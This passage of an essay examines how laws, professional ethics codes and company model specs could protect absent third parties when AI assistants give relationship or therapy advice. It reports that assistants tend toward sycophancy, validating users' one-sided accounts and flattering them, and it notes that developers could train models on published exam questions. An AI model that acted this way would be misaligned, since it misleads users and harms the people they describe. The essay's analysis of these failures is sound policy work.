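The sources disagree partly because Moen lists only laws he could read on an official site, but mostly because they define "ban" differently. Utah permits mental health chatbots, so it belongs on a list of AI therapy laws but not on a list of bans. Tennessee restricts only advertising, yet Ruder counts it as a ban. By that standard the total should be higher, because several states have similar rules on professional titles in their laws on companion chatbots, which are products that simulate a friend or partner. Tobey, Carr and Atleson note in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’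 Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) that misrepresentation of licensed services is a common theme of these laws. Manatt Health found rules against posing as a mental health provider in six chatbot laws enacted in 2026, in Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. These accounts clearly show a ban on companies offering AI therapy directly to the public only in Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont.

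Unlike the bans, Utah's law addresses the company's conflict of interest. A mental health chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before use, again after a user has been away for seven days, and whenever someone asks. The company may not sell or share users' health information or what they type, or use what they type to target advertisements. The Division of Consumer Protection enforces the law, with a maximum penalty that Moen puts at $2,500 per violation, and a company that files a safety policy gains a legal defence. If Dana used such a chatbot, the limit on selling what she types would also cover what she wrote about Mark. This would benefit him slightly, probably by accident, but it would not change what the chatbot told her.

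### Letting a machine practise under supervision

An approval scheme instead allows a machine to do some reserved work if it proves safe. Utah does this through agreements that relax particular rules for one company in exchange for oversight. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and after that they check only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

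An earlier Utah agreement, from January 2026, lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Manatt Health describes a longer period of supervision there, in which physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, review those for the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check 5–10% each month. Utah also made an agreement with an AI psychiatry company in March 2026, extending the approach to mental health care.

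A perfect record in these stages only limits how high the error rate could be. If an AI system makes a serious error with a fraction p of its patients, the chance that n patients in a row pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n. A perfect record with 100 patients is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 3%, and 500 patients without an error would be compatible with a rate of about 0.6%. Such rates may be acceptable for an acne cream, but for an assistant that advises millions of people about their families, 0.6% would mean about 6,000 serious errors per million users. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error.

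A reviewer who reads Dana's conversation probably wouldn't notice if the assistant had wrongly accepted that Mark is a narcissist. The reviewer has only her account of Mark, the same evidence the assistant had, and the transcript may look like a kind and sensible reply to an upset woman. A physician who checks a prescription, by contrast, can compare it with the patient's history and a photograph of the skin.

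Some proposals would turn such pilots into permanent licences. Bills in Idaho and Iowa, based on a model from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would have created a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice with power to license AI providers. According to Manatt Health, a company would first receive a two-year provisional licence, while the state supervised the system and tested its safety. The level of licence would depend on how independently the system worked and what clinical tasks it performed. Manatt did not expect either bill to advance in 2026, because both legislatures had adjourned for the year. Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), consider whether clinical AI that works independently should go through something like a clinician's licensing rather than only the approval process for medical devices.

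Losing a licence of this kind would be a more useful sanction than most of the statutes provide, because the company would lose the revenue from the product. The approval would have to cover a particular version of the model, together with the instructions, memory and filters around it. Otherwise the company could substitute a different system and keep the licence. A developer may retrain a model several times a year, so it can change much faster than a human therapist does, and each update could require repeating at least part of the testing.

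### An examination for fairness to absent people

License applicants in California must pass a law and ethics exam. A similar exam for an AI assistant could test how it treats people outside the conversation. Nothing in Manatt Health's account of the Utah pilots or the Idaho and Iowa bills suggests that anyone has planned this.

The examiners would need cases in which they knew both sides. One part of the exam could use the two-sided test from the ELEPHANT study. It would pair Dana's version of the quarrel with Mark's and fail assistants that too often clear both of blame. Five hundred pairs would be enough to measure a rate like GPT-5's 22% to within about four percentage points.

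An assistant could pass this part by blaming everyone or by refusing to comment. So the examination would also need cases with established facts, including some in which the absent person is dangerous. If a woman writes that her partner has choked her, an assistant that urges her to consider his point of view should fail. Without such cases, a test meant to protect Mark could train assistants to doubt people who truthfully report abuse.

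Other cases could ask the assistant to write the message to Dana's family. Markers would check whether it presents her claims as hers or as established facts, and whether it adds a diagnosis. Testers would also need to argue with the assistant, since pushback makes it more likely to back down. They would have to test the public product with its memory switched on, because API results can be misleadingly good.

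Setting the pass mark would be difficult. Reddit's verdicts, though good enough for research, are a poor basis for refusing a licence, and a panel of experienced family therapists would disagree on many cases. It is also unclear how well licensed therapists would do, because the studies compared the models with Reddit users and paid online workers. Developers would train their models on any published questions, so a regulator would have to keep the cases secret and replace them often. That is expensive, but professional examiners already do something similar.

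### Why Dana's question falls outside the law

Even a good examination would protect Mark only if the assistant needed a licence to answer his sister, Dana, and under existing laws it almost certainly doesn't. She asks a general-purpose assistant for an opinion about him and help with a message, both of which a friend could give her without a licence.

The assistant is not "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care, so Nevada's ban does not cover it. Tennessee's law applies only if the company advertises the assistant as a professional. Utah's law concerns mental health chatbots. Colorado's act has no general ban on companies, and it exempts coaching, journaling and other wellness tools that do not diagnose or treat disorders and that clearly disclose they are no substitute for clinical care.

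Illinois is the hardest case, because its definition of therapy includes services that "improve" someone's mental health, and advice about a painful quarrel might do that. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that are public and do not claim to offer therapy. A conversation with an assistant may or may not count as "self-help material". A regulator that read the act broadly enough to cover an answer to Dana's question would also need a reason to exclude a magazine's advice column.

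The assistant comes closer to reserved work when Dana asks whether Mark is a narcissist. If it answers that he has narcissistic personality disorder, it has offered a diagnosis. The Illinois definition refers to diagnosing "an individual's" mental health and does not specify that the individual must be the client, so read literally it could include Mark. But the act's stated purpose is to protect people who seek therapy, and a regulator would probably apply it to services for the person using the product. The assistant can also avoid the issue by saying that Mark "sounds narcissistic", which is an insult rather than a diagnosis but may harm his relationships with relatives nearly as much.

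A legislature could extend the licence to all relationship advice from machines. Relationships were a common subject of requests for guidance in Anthropic's data, so a general assistant would need the licence or have to refuse many ordinary questions. The state would also need to define relationship advice, which might include helping Dana word a message to her family or plan a difficult meeting with a colleague.

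### Competence, access and the interests of therapists

Supporters of licensing point out that it requires proof of skill before anyone gets hurt, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards. Nevada's social workers' association (NASW-NV), which campaigned for that state's law, argues in *AI regulation in Nevada* that AI products were flooding the market with offers of therapy but had no credentials, oversight or accountability. Licensing also makes one person answerable. In Illinois, a professional who uses AI for notes or billing is fully responsible for its outputs. A board can then discipline that professional, even if no client has the money or the evidence to sue.

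These advantages depend on a licensed person being involved. A ban on AI therapy removes the product without making the company competent or subjecting it to a board's discipline. Users who wanted the product may go to a therapist, a general-purpose assistant, or nobody.

Many of them cannot easily go to a therapist. Senator Padilla's office, while arguing for the California ban, acknowledged that nearly a third of the state's residents live in areas with too few mental health providers. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's law could deny people a new form of safe and effective treatment. That is a serious loss if the treatment works. The evidence on sycophancy gives reason to doubt that it does, at least for advice on quarrels, but this evidence comes mostly from general assistants and does not show that a carefully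 supervised therapy product would behave the same way. The bans may push people towards less carefully supervised general assistants, because regulators can identify products built for therapy more easily.

Therapists also have a financial interest in these laws. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the sponsors of SB 903 as the California Psychological Association, the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists and the California Behavioral Health Association. The Illinois act's stated purpose mentions only people who need care, but a description quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) adds the aim of "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers. The rules fit that interest well, since they let therapists use AI to cut their paperwork but forbid it from competing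 for their clients. A similar dispute arose in Utah in April 2026, when the state's Medical Licensing Board demanded the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, complaining that nobody had consulted it and that only licensed practitioners should oversee refills. The state refused but promised to consult the board in future.

This is a reason to prefer rules like Utah's, which a good AI product could eventually satisfy, over rules that exclude every product however well it performs. The professions may still be right about the danger, since they know more than legislators about what careless therapy does.

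### Therapy as speech

Scope-of-practice rules also face a constitutional difficulty, because a chatbot's work consists entirely of words. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who offers only talk therapy, challenged a state law against conversion therapy for minors, meaning therapy that aims to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that two lower courts upheld the law on the ground that it regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally. The US Supreme Court reversed in March 2026 by eight votes to one.

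Reports of the ruling differ slightly. Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026) states that the Court found a violation of Chiles's free speech rights. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) states that the Court held that a law regulating talk therapy according to the counsellor's viewpoint must survive strict scrutiny. Under that test, which few laws pass, the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

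The reach of the ruling is disputed. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, called the question before the Court "a narrow one" (Mauler and Osorio, *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*, 2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that the ruling could undermine the states' power to regulate medical care. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* similarly criticizes the Court for treating health professionals' words as the expression of a viewpoint, when they were once treated as part of giving care.

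Title rules would probably survive a free speech challenge, since states may punish false commercial claims. The Illinois ban is more vulnerable. It applies only to conversations with a certain purpose, so a court might treat it as a restriction on content. The ban is neutral between viewpoints, because an unlicensed therapist breaks it whatever advice they give, but content restrictions are presumptively unconstitutional even when they are neutral in this way. A state would reply that it is regulating who may practise a profession, as it has for decades. Courts have also not settled whether a model's replies count as the company's speech. In April 2026 xAI challenged Colorado's general AI law partly on free speech grounds, Manatt Health reports, and the legislature replaced the law with a much narrower one the next month.

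A rule written to protect Mark would be the most vulnerable under the ruling. If a state forbade assistants to agree with a user that an absent relative was at fault, but let them suggest that the user might be, it would favour one view of a family quarrel over another, which is the kind of law the Court subjected to strict scrutiny. The paired test has a better chance of surviving because it penalises an assistant for giving each narrator a different answer, regardless of which sibling is right. A company that adopted either rule for its own assistant would not face this problem, since the First Amendment restricts only the government.

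## Codes of ethics: what they say about absent people, and who would enforce them on an AI

A company can adopt a rule of fairness to absent people like Mark without waiting for a legislature, and it can draw on existing professional codes. Psychologists, psychiatrists, family therapists and mediators have all had to decide what they may say about people they haven't met. Their codes protect absent people less than one might expect, and they differ on how much a professional owes to the other side of a quarrel.

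### Opinions about people nobody has examined

The rule closest to Dana's question is Standard 9.01 in the American Psychological Association's current code. Psychologists may give an opinion about someone's psychological characteristics only after examining that person well enough to support it. If they can't arrange an examination despite reasonable efforts, they must record those efforts, explain how the missing information affects the opinion's reliability, and limit their conclusions. If they are reviewing records or advising a colleague and the opinion doesn't require an examination, they must explain that and name their sources.

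The standard refers to "individuals", not clients, so it protects Mark as well as Dana. A psychologist who told Dana that Mark had narcissistic personality disorder, after hearing only her story, would appear to breach it. But the standard limits only opinions about his psychology, so the psychologist could still tell Dana that Mark had treated her badly, or help her write him an angry letter.

The association's December 2024 draft is stricter in that psychologists could offer evaluative statements only about clients and other recipients of their services whom they had assessed or whose records they had reviewed. Read literally, this rules out any opinion about Mark. But the draft is also looser, because the rule applies only to psychologists who carry out testing, assessment or evaluation. A therapist could argue that a remark about a client's brother is none of these.

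Psychiatrists have a better-known rule that covers fewer people. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* reported that more than a thousand psychiatrists considered Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for US president, psychologically unfit for office. The American Psychiatric Association later adopted what became known as the Goldwater Rule, which covers people who are in the public eye or who have disclosed information about themselves through public media. A psychiatrist may discuss psychiatric issues in general, but may not offer a professional opinion about such a person without examining them and obtaining proper authorisation.

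*The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016) says the rule exists largely to protect psychiatry's credibility and to keep diagnostic language out of personal and political attacks. It also acknowledges that the rule can silence psychiatrists who sincerely fear that someone in high office is unstable. The rule doesn't cover Mark, because he is a private person and Dana's conversation is private. But the concern about using diagnoses to attack people also applies to a family quarrel.

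A custody case in the American Psychiatric Association's *Opinions of the Ethics Committee on The Principles of Medical Ethics* (2025) is much closer to Mark's position. Someone had given a court a report on a mother's mental state, based only on her child's hospital records and an interview with her ex-husband. The committee answered that this was inappropriate, because custody evaluators should examine everyone involved. If reasonable efforts fail, a psychiatrist may give an opinion that clearly states the limits of its sources, but should give none if the sources are inadequate. Like Mark, the mother was described by someone on the other side of a family dispute to people who would decide something important about her family.

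The committee also protects the privacy of relatives a patient talks about in therapy. A psychiatrist who makes a training video from a session must not reveal information about those relatives. The association's principles bind its members. The committee's opinions help members interpret those principles but are not official positions.

The rules for family therapists and counsellors concentrate on courts. The California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists (CAMFT) expects members to anticipate being asked in legal proceedings for opinions beyond their knowledge or role, and to make those limits clear to the court. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code requires counsellors doing forensic evaluations to produce objective findings they can substantiate, for instance by examining the person or reviewing records. Neither rule is aimed at what a therapist tells a client in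 an ordinary session.

### Therapists may take sides and mediators may not

A mediator helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, adopted by three American legal and dispute-resolution organisations in 2005, requires a mediator to act without favouritism, bias or prejudice, and to withdraw if that becomes impossible. The American Psychological Association's forensic guidelines also distinguish a psychologist who mediates, and may serve as a neutral third party, from one who provides therapy. If Dana and Mark hired a mediator, the mediator would owe them both the same duties.

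Dana's therapist would owe him far less. The medical principles that psychiatrists follow make responsibility to the patient "paramount". The psychologists' code mentions the welfare and rights of "other affected persons", but only in one of its unenforceable principles.

The difference depends mainly on who the client is. Psychologists who agree to see several members of a family must clarify at the outset which of them are clients and what relationship they will have with each. The American Psychiatric Association's committee advises that if a couple divorces after seeing a psychiatrist together, the psychiatrist cannot testify for one spouse without the other's consent, because both have an equal claim to confidentiality. Mark would gain this kind of protection by joining the sessions, but he has no such option with Dana's assistant.

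Mark may, however, be using the same product. A psychiatrist at a small college clinic asked the committee about a similar problem. Patients there sometimes describe a painful break-up with someone who is also a patient at the clinic. Telling them so would breach the other patient's confidence, so the clinic generally continued treatment unless its staff could no longer be reasonably impartial or effective. The committee found this reasonable. An assistant should likewise not use Mark's conversations to correct Dana's account, even if the company could link the two. It can only give each of them answers that would still be fair if the other's story turned out to be true.

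An assistant that helps Dana privately resembles a therapist more than a mediator, and need not be neutral about what she wants for her mother. But the codes are stricter when a professional's words will influence other people's decisions, as in reports and testimony. Like a custody report, Dana's message to her relatives may influence what others decide, so the assistant should take more care with what it says about Mark in the message than in its conversation with Dana.

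### How language models measured up as counsellors

Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed comparison of language models with these codes in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. They studied versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 that people had prompted to act as counsellors using cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps clients examine and change unhelpful thoughts.

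Over 18 months, seven peer counsellors with CBT training wrote and refined the prompts. They tested the prompts in 110 self-counselling sessions with the models and discussed the results in 60 focus groups. The researchers also created 27 simulated sessions from published transcripts of human peer counselling. They gave a model the conversation up to something the client had said and had it write the next reply. Three licensed clinical psychologists then looked for ethical violations and harm.

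Iftikhar and colleagues identified 15 kinds of violation from both sets of observations. Some models gave long lectures, some offered the same standard advice whatever the client's circumstances, and some mishandled crises. The kind most relevant to Mark was excessive validation of users' harmful beliefs about themselves and others. In one session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born. The model called this "a very significant pain" and remarked on how heavy a burden it was. All three psychologists thought the model had made things worse by reinforcing the belief instead of challenging it.

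The model's wording was cautious, since it mentioned only a "feeling" that the father "might" wish this. The psychologists still objected, which suggests that hedging does not make up for failing to examine a belief. They had not heard from the father either, so they could not know that the client was wrong about him. Their criticism is most convincing as a point about method, namely that a therapist would have helped her look at the evidence.

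The paper treats this as harm to the client and has no separate category for harm to the father. It quotes practitioners' duty to safeguard the "welfare and rights of those with whom they interact" but omits the words "other affected persons", which come later in the same sentence of the psychologists' code. Brown University's *New study* (2025), a summary of the research, mentions negative beliefs about others, but it too treats these as a risk to users.

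Ignoring an absent person can also fail the user. In another example, a client from the Global South wrote that she had broken her community's rules, that her mother had found out and was hurt, and that seeing this made her sad. She was worried about her mother, but the model assured her that her own worth did not depend on anyone else's actions or words. One psychologist objected that this reply had nothing to do with the client's culture, religion or values.

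The study shows that these failures occur, but not how often. It did not assess human therapists in the same way, and its panel was small, with three psychologists from one country. The simulated replies also followed conversations steered by a human counsellor, so a model had little chance to make a misunderstanding worse over several turns. Some violations follow from what a chatbot is. For example, the raters counted phrases such as "I understand" as deceptive because a model has no self that could understand. All the models are now old, but the more recent tests of how often assistants clear both narrators of blame suggest that one-sided agreement persists in newer models.

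### Turning the rules into instructions for Dana's assistant

A developer could base instructions on these codes. The simplest is not to diagnose Mark. When Dana asks whether he is a narcissist, the assistant can explain what narcissistic personality disorder involves and why nobody could identify it from a sister's account. The Goldwater Rule allows psychiatrists to give this kind of general information. The assistant should also avoid saying that Mark "sounds narcissistic". That wording might fall outside a licensing law, but Standard 9.01 covers psychological characteristics, not only formal diagnoses.

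The assistant should base its conclusions on what Dana has told it. Suppose she writes that Mark cancelled their mother's carer without consulting her. The assistant can reply that, from her description, he left her out of an important decision and she has reason to be upset. It should then name the most important missing fact, such as whether their mother had asked him to cancel. A standard disclaimer at the end of every reply would not be enough, since psychologists have to explain how gaps in their information affect their conclusions.

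The assistant should also ask Dana how Mark would explain what he did. None of the provisions above requires a therapist to ask this, but good therapists often use questions to help clients examine their own thinking, and the answer may help Dana prepare for a difficult conversation. One such question is probably enough, because Dana may reasonably feel cross-examined if the assistant keeps asking on Mark's behalf.

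In the message to the family, the assistant should present Dana's claims as hers. "I was hurt that nobody asked me about the carer" is something she knows, while "Mark is trying to control Mum" states his motive as a fact. The message should also leave out private information about Mark that the relatives don't need. Dana can still express anger and argue firmly for the care she wants.

If she later mentions telling her aunt that an AI had confirmed Mark was a narcissist, the assistant should say that it didn't confirm this and suggest that she let her aunt know. Under the American Psychological Association's code, psychologists who learn that someone has misrepresented their work must take reasonable steps to correct the misrepresentation.

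Some of these instructions would be easier to train than others. A developer can check fairly reliably whether a reply contains a diagnosis, but will find it harder to detect that an assistant has accepted Dana's whole account of the quarrel. Attempts to train away this tendency have had little success so far.

### When the user describes abuse

Suppose a different user writes that her husband controls her money, reads her messages and has threatened to hurt her if she leaves. If the assistant asks how he would explain this, it could lead her to doubt a danger she has judged correctly. The phrase "if what you say is true" may sound like disbelief, and suggesting that she discuss it calmly with him could get her hurt.

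The codes do not require this kind of balance. Standard 9.01 restricts opinions about the husband's psychology, but leaves a psychologist free to comment on his behaviour and the risk to his wife. An assistant can therefore tell her that what she describes is abuse, and help her find a specialist service, without speculating about a personality disorder. Even mediators, whose role is to be neutral, must take appropriate steps under their model standards if they learn of domestic abuse between the parties, which can include ending the mediation.

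An assistant can give safety advice based on a wife's account alone because doubting a true account would do much more harm than believing a false one. Suppose it would do 20 times as much harm, and let p be the probability that her account is true. Believing her then does less expected harm whenever 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 5%). If she asks for a message to her husband's employer, and sending a false accusation would be as harmful as withholding a true one, the threshold rises to 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an assistant can fully support her plans to get to safety while taking more care over what it tells others about him.

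She may well need to tell others. A statement for the police or a lawyer should set out what she saw and heard, with dates, and make clear what she is inferring. Such a statement is fairer to the husband than a diagnosis, and more useful to her as evidence.

The hardest part is recognising which kind of conversation it is. Dana might mention only in her tenth message that Mark once blocked the door to stop her leaving. An abusive husband might describe himself as the victim. A sensible rule would be that the assistant stops asking for the other person's point of view when it sees signs of danger, but the ban on diagnosis stays in place. A man who uses the assistant to build a case against the wife he abuses would then get safety advice he doesn't need, but not a professional-sounding label to use against her.

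Iftikhar and colleagues also found problems that a clumsy demand for balance could make worse. Peer counsellors reported that models sometimes blamed users for their own distress. One said that messages describing a woman as the perpetrator were frequently flagged as breaking the platform's terms, while a session about a male perpetrator continued normally. This is one counsellor's experience with old systems, but an assistant with the same fault would badly serve a man trying to report abuse by his wife. Any test that uses reports of abuse should therefore include some from men.

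### The codes that companies write for their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document that works somewhat like a professional code for their models. Anthropic released a long new version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. The version described here is from December 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI both reject sycophancy. Anthropic wants Claude to give honest opinions instead of telling people what they want to hear, and OpenAI wants its assistant to help users, not flatter them. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant may empathise with a user's reasons for holding a view, but should not change its own position just to agree. This would apply when Dana objects to an answer about Mark.

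Anthropic asks Claude not to encourage people to use or rely on it more than is good for them. In its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its assistant to pursue revenue for the company as a goal in itself. These rules usefully limit what a model writes, but they do not govern the company's own decisions. Every ChatGPT reply could comply with the Model Spec, and OpenAI could still choose between two versions of ChatGPT based on how often users return.

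Anthropic gives more explicit attention to people outside the conversation. It asks Claude to care about the people its actions affect, as well as those it talks to. It also expects Claude to meet the standards of a good professional, which include not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of the people it works for. When weighing a possible harm, Claude should consider whether those who would bear it have consented, and Mark has not. OpenAI's protections for other people mostly concern privacy, hateful content and help with wrongdoing, and Dana's request does not clearly fall under any of these.

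Neither document has a close equivalent of Standard 9.01. Anthropic generally prefers developing Claude's judgement to giving it strict rules, and Claude may conclude without a rule that it should not diagnose Mark. A specific rule would still be easier for outsiders to test. It would also have little downside for the company, because Dana loses very little when an assistant declines to diagnose her brother.

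### Who writes the code and who enforces it

Professionals also write their own codes and have interests to protect, but a professional code applies equally to competing practitioners, and a government can adopt it as law or replace it. According to the HPCA, Australia's Psychology Board introduced its own code because it expected this to make regulation more effective and consistent, and designed it to reflect the expectations of the wider community as well as those of psychologists. Anthropic and OpenAI can consult outsiders, but each makes the final decision about its own document, and their competitors can ignore both documents.

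Professional codes change slowly. The American Psychological Association's task force received more than 2,650 comments on its draft and was still revising it a year later. NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* explains that the American Counseling Association opened its draft to comments from anyone, including non-members, and planned to present the final version to its governing board in autumn 2026. Public consultation does not guarantee much scrutiny. PCA complained in *Provide your Feedback on the New Ethics Code by 4/24!* (2026) that only 80 people had engaged with the draft by the time of the association's conference. A company can change a rule within weeks, which is valuable for correcting bad rules when models change so quickly, but also lets it weaken good ones.

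The larger differences are in enforcement. Under the psychologists' code, a psychologist who learns that another has seriously harmed someone through an ethical violation must take further action if an informal approach won't resolve it, such as referring the case to a licensing board, unless this would breach confidentiality. A user who objects to an AI assistant's advice can usually only complain to the company that supplies the assistant.

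Even finding the responsible person at an AI developer may be difficult. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) found that none of the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek identified who among the company's staff, managers or board was accountable for responsible AI. The study did not cover Anthropic. In *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026) describe AI counselling as having no one clearly answerable for it, because responsibility is spread across designers, providers, regulators and users.

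Users may also see no reason to complain. Bertina and Shakeri cite an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's answers to 50 personal dilemmas as more balanced than those of newspaper advice columnists, although the participants still preferred to consult a human about their own problems. But Dana can't judge how balanced an answer about Mark is without hearing from him.

A professional also cannot easily escape an investigation. Under the *Code of Ethics* of the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy, the ethics committee completes its investigation even if the accused member resigns. If the association publishes the outcome, it discloses that the member tried to leave. No equivalent committee has to finish investigating an AI model's bad advice after a company withdraws the model.

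A company can retrain a model for all its users at once, whereas disciplining one therapist does little to change the others. Anthropic's work on relationship advice suggests that using a written standard in training can improve a model. Company codes may therefore shape conduct better than professional codes do, but they give outsiders almost no way to act when a company neglects its code.

### Making AI engineering a profession

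Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes regulating the people who build AI. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, she argues that harmful systems come from engineers who either don't know how to build better ones or work for companies that tell them not to. She would require engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would develop technical standards for particular fields and discipline its own members. Sharma thinks this would prevent harm earlier than lawsuits do and draw on expertise that governments lack.

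The licence would matter most when an engineer disagreed with an employer. Suppose tests show that a new version of Dana's assistant is more sycophantic than the old one, but more users return to it, and a manager wants to release it. Today, if an engineer refuses, the manager can replace them with someone more willing. If every qualified replacement had to follow the same code, the manager would gain much less by doing so.

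Existing codes contain rules for such conflicts. Psychologists whose organisation makes demands that conflict with their code must explain the conflict, make their commitment to the code known, and try to resolve the conflict in line with the code. In a 2024 opinion, the American Psychiatric Association's committee advised that psychiatrists who go into business with a company must have contracts that give them a realistic way to leave if the company's practices prove unethical, without non-compete clauses harsh enough to deter them. A duty to refuse would mean little for AI engineers without similar protection.

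One objection is that no single engineer makes an assistant sycophantic, since raters, training methods and release decisions can all contribute. To address this, a rule could require a named engineer to approve each release, much as a licensed engineer signs the plans for a bridge. The engineer would need the authority to delay a release, because otherwise the company could blame them for a decision they didn't control.

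A more serious problem is that the AI field may not know enough to set a standard. Psychologists have an established standard of competent practice, but AI developers are still working out how to reduce sycophancy, and their methods change every few months. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought this premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. American engineering boards later offered a licensing exam in software engineering anyway, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it in five sittings. Most software jobs never required the licence, so the low turnout is weak evidence of how a compulsory licence would work.

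Licensing could also protect established engineers and large companies from competition, as critics say therapy licences protect therapists. It might be hard to apply to volunteers who improve freely available models, or to engineers in other countries. A state could avoid part of this problem by requiring a licensed engineer's approval for any assistant sold to its residents, wherever the company built it.

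An engineer's code could serve Mark better than the medical one in Sharma's title. Doctors put the patient first, but the National Society of Professional Engineers' code requires members to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, and that public includes Mark even though he has never used the assistant. An engineering board could also act without a complaint from him, by testing the assistant on paired accounts of the same quarrel and asking the engineer who approved it to explain the results.

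## Information fiduciaries: the original proposal and why it was not enacted

An older proposal, from privacy law, would bind the company itself rather than the engineers who build an assistant, as licensing would. It would treat a digital company as an information fiduciary, which owes fiduciary duties because people entrust it with personal information. Legal scholars developed the idea for internet providers, search engines and social networks, years before people began confiding in chatbots.

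### Kerr and Solove

Ian Kerr, a Canadian law professor, made the earliest case for treating some online service providers as fiduciaries in 2001. In a passage Solove quotes on TeachPrivacy, Kerr wrote that some relationships between these providers and their users "display all of the constituent elements of a fiduciary relationship". If he was right, a court could hold some providers to fiduciary duties without a new statute.

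Solove reached a similar position in his 2004 book *The Digital Person*, without knowing of Kerr's article. He argued that companies collecting and using personal information should have a fiduciary relationship with the people it concerns. He was more interested in the thinking behind fiduciary law than in its existing rules. He had in mind a 1928 New York decision by Judge Benjamin Cardozo, which held trustees to "something stricter than the morals of the market place". Solove thought courts and legislators could adapt that standard to any powerful body that holds people's data, including government agencies, schools and hospitals.

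### Balkin's argument

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made the idea prominent. He introduced it in a blog post, *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), developed it in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), and applied it to social media in *Fixing Social Media’s Grand Bargain* (2018).

Balkin first points out that the company knows much more than its users do. It can record their contacts, locations and even keystrokes, while they can see almost nothing of how it works. They also can't judge what they are giving away, because details that look harmless may become revealing once a company combines them. Balkin therefore thinks that informed consumer choice cannot keep these companies in check and that users have to trust them.

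Patients and legal clients must tell professionals things that could be used against them, so the law imposes duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty on those professionals. Balkin concludes that digital companies that create the same kind of dependence should owe a version of the same duties. But "Facebook is not your doctor or lawyer," he writes, and what a company owes should depend on its service and on what its users reasonably expect.

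The duties of care and confidentiality would require a company to keep data secure and to share it only with others who accept the same obligations, so that the duties, in Balkin's phrase, "run with the data". The duty of loyalty would forbid the company to enrich itself at its users' expense, or to use their data to manipulate them or get them addicted. At a minimum, it could not win people's trust in order to betray it. A company could not escape these duties by rewriting its privacy policy.

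Balkin's main example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Aleksandr Kogan, a data scientist working for the political consulting company Cambridge Analytica, used a personality quiz to obtain data from 300,000 Facebook users and all their Facebook friends, an estimated 87 million people. The company used the data to target political advertisements. Balkin argues that Facebook breached all three duties because it failed to vet its partners or bind them to protect the data, and let them manipulate its users for profit. For each person who took the quiz, Kogan obtained data on roughly 290 others. Those friends had Facebook accounts, so Facebook would have owed them duties as users, whereas Mark may have no account with the company whose assistant his sister consults.

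Finally, Balkin argues by analogy with lawyers that the First Amendment allows the government to restrict what an information fiduciary does with its users' data. A stranger who overhears a secret may generally publish it, but a lawyer may not publish a client's secret, and the First Amendment does not protect one who does. Balkin rejects the objection that this exception covers only professions that existed when the amendment was ratified in 1791, because the law has recognised new kinds of fiduciary since then.

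### The grand bargain

In 2016 Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, proposed in *The Atlantic* letting companies choose whether to become information fiduciaries. Techdirt's *Would You Be Tempted By This 'Grand Bargain' On Privacy?* quotes the terms. A company that joined would follow fair information practices, disclose breaches, and promise not to use personal data to discriminate unfairly against users or abuse their trust. It would sell or pass on data only to those who agreed to similar rules. In return, the federal government would override many state and local laws.

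This made it easier to win support for the proposal. *How to Exercise the Power You Didn’t Ask For*, an article on Zittrain's website, reports that the proposal appealed to both parties in Congress because it protected consumers "without the need for heavy-handed government intervention". Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, also sounded supportive.

### Khan and Pozen's objections

The main critique, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), was by Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen of Columbia Law School. In *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019), a post on Balkin's blog, Pozen called the proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair". He and Khan agreed with Balkin that the large platforms needed regulation, but thought Balkin had chosen the wrong kind.

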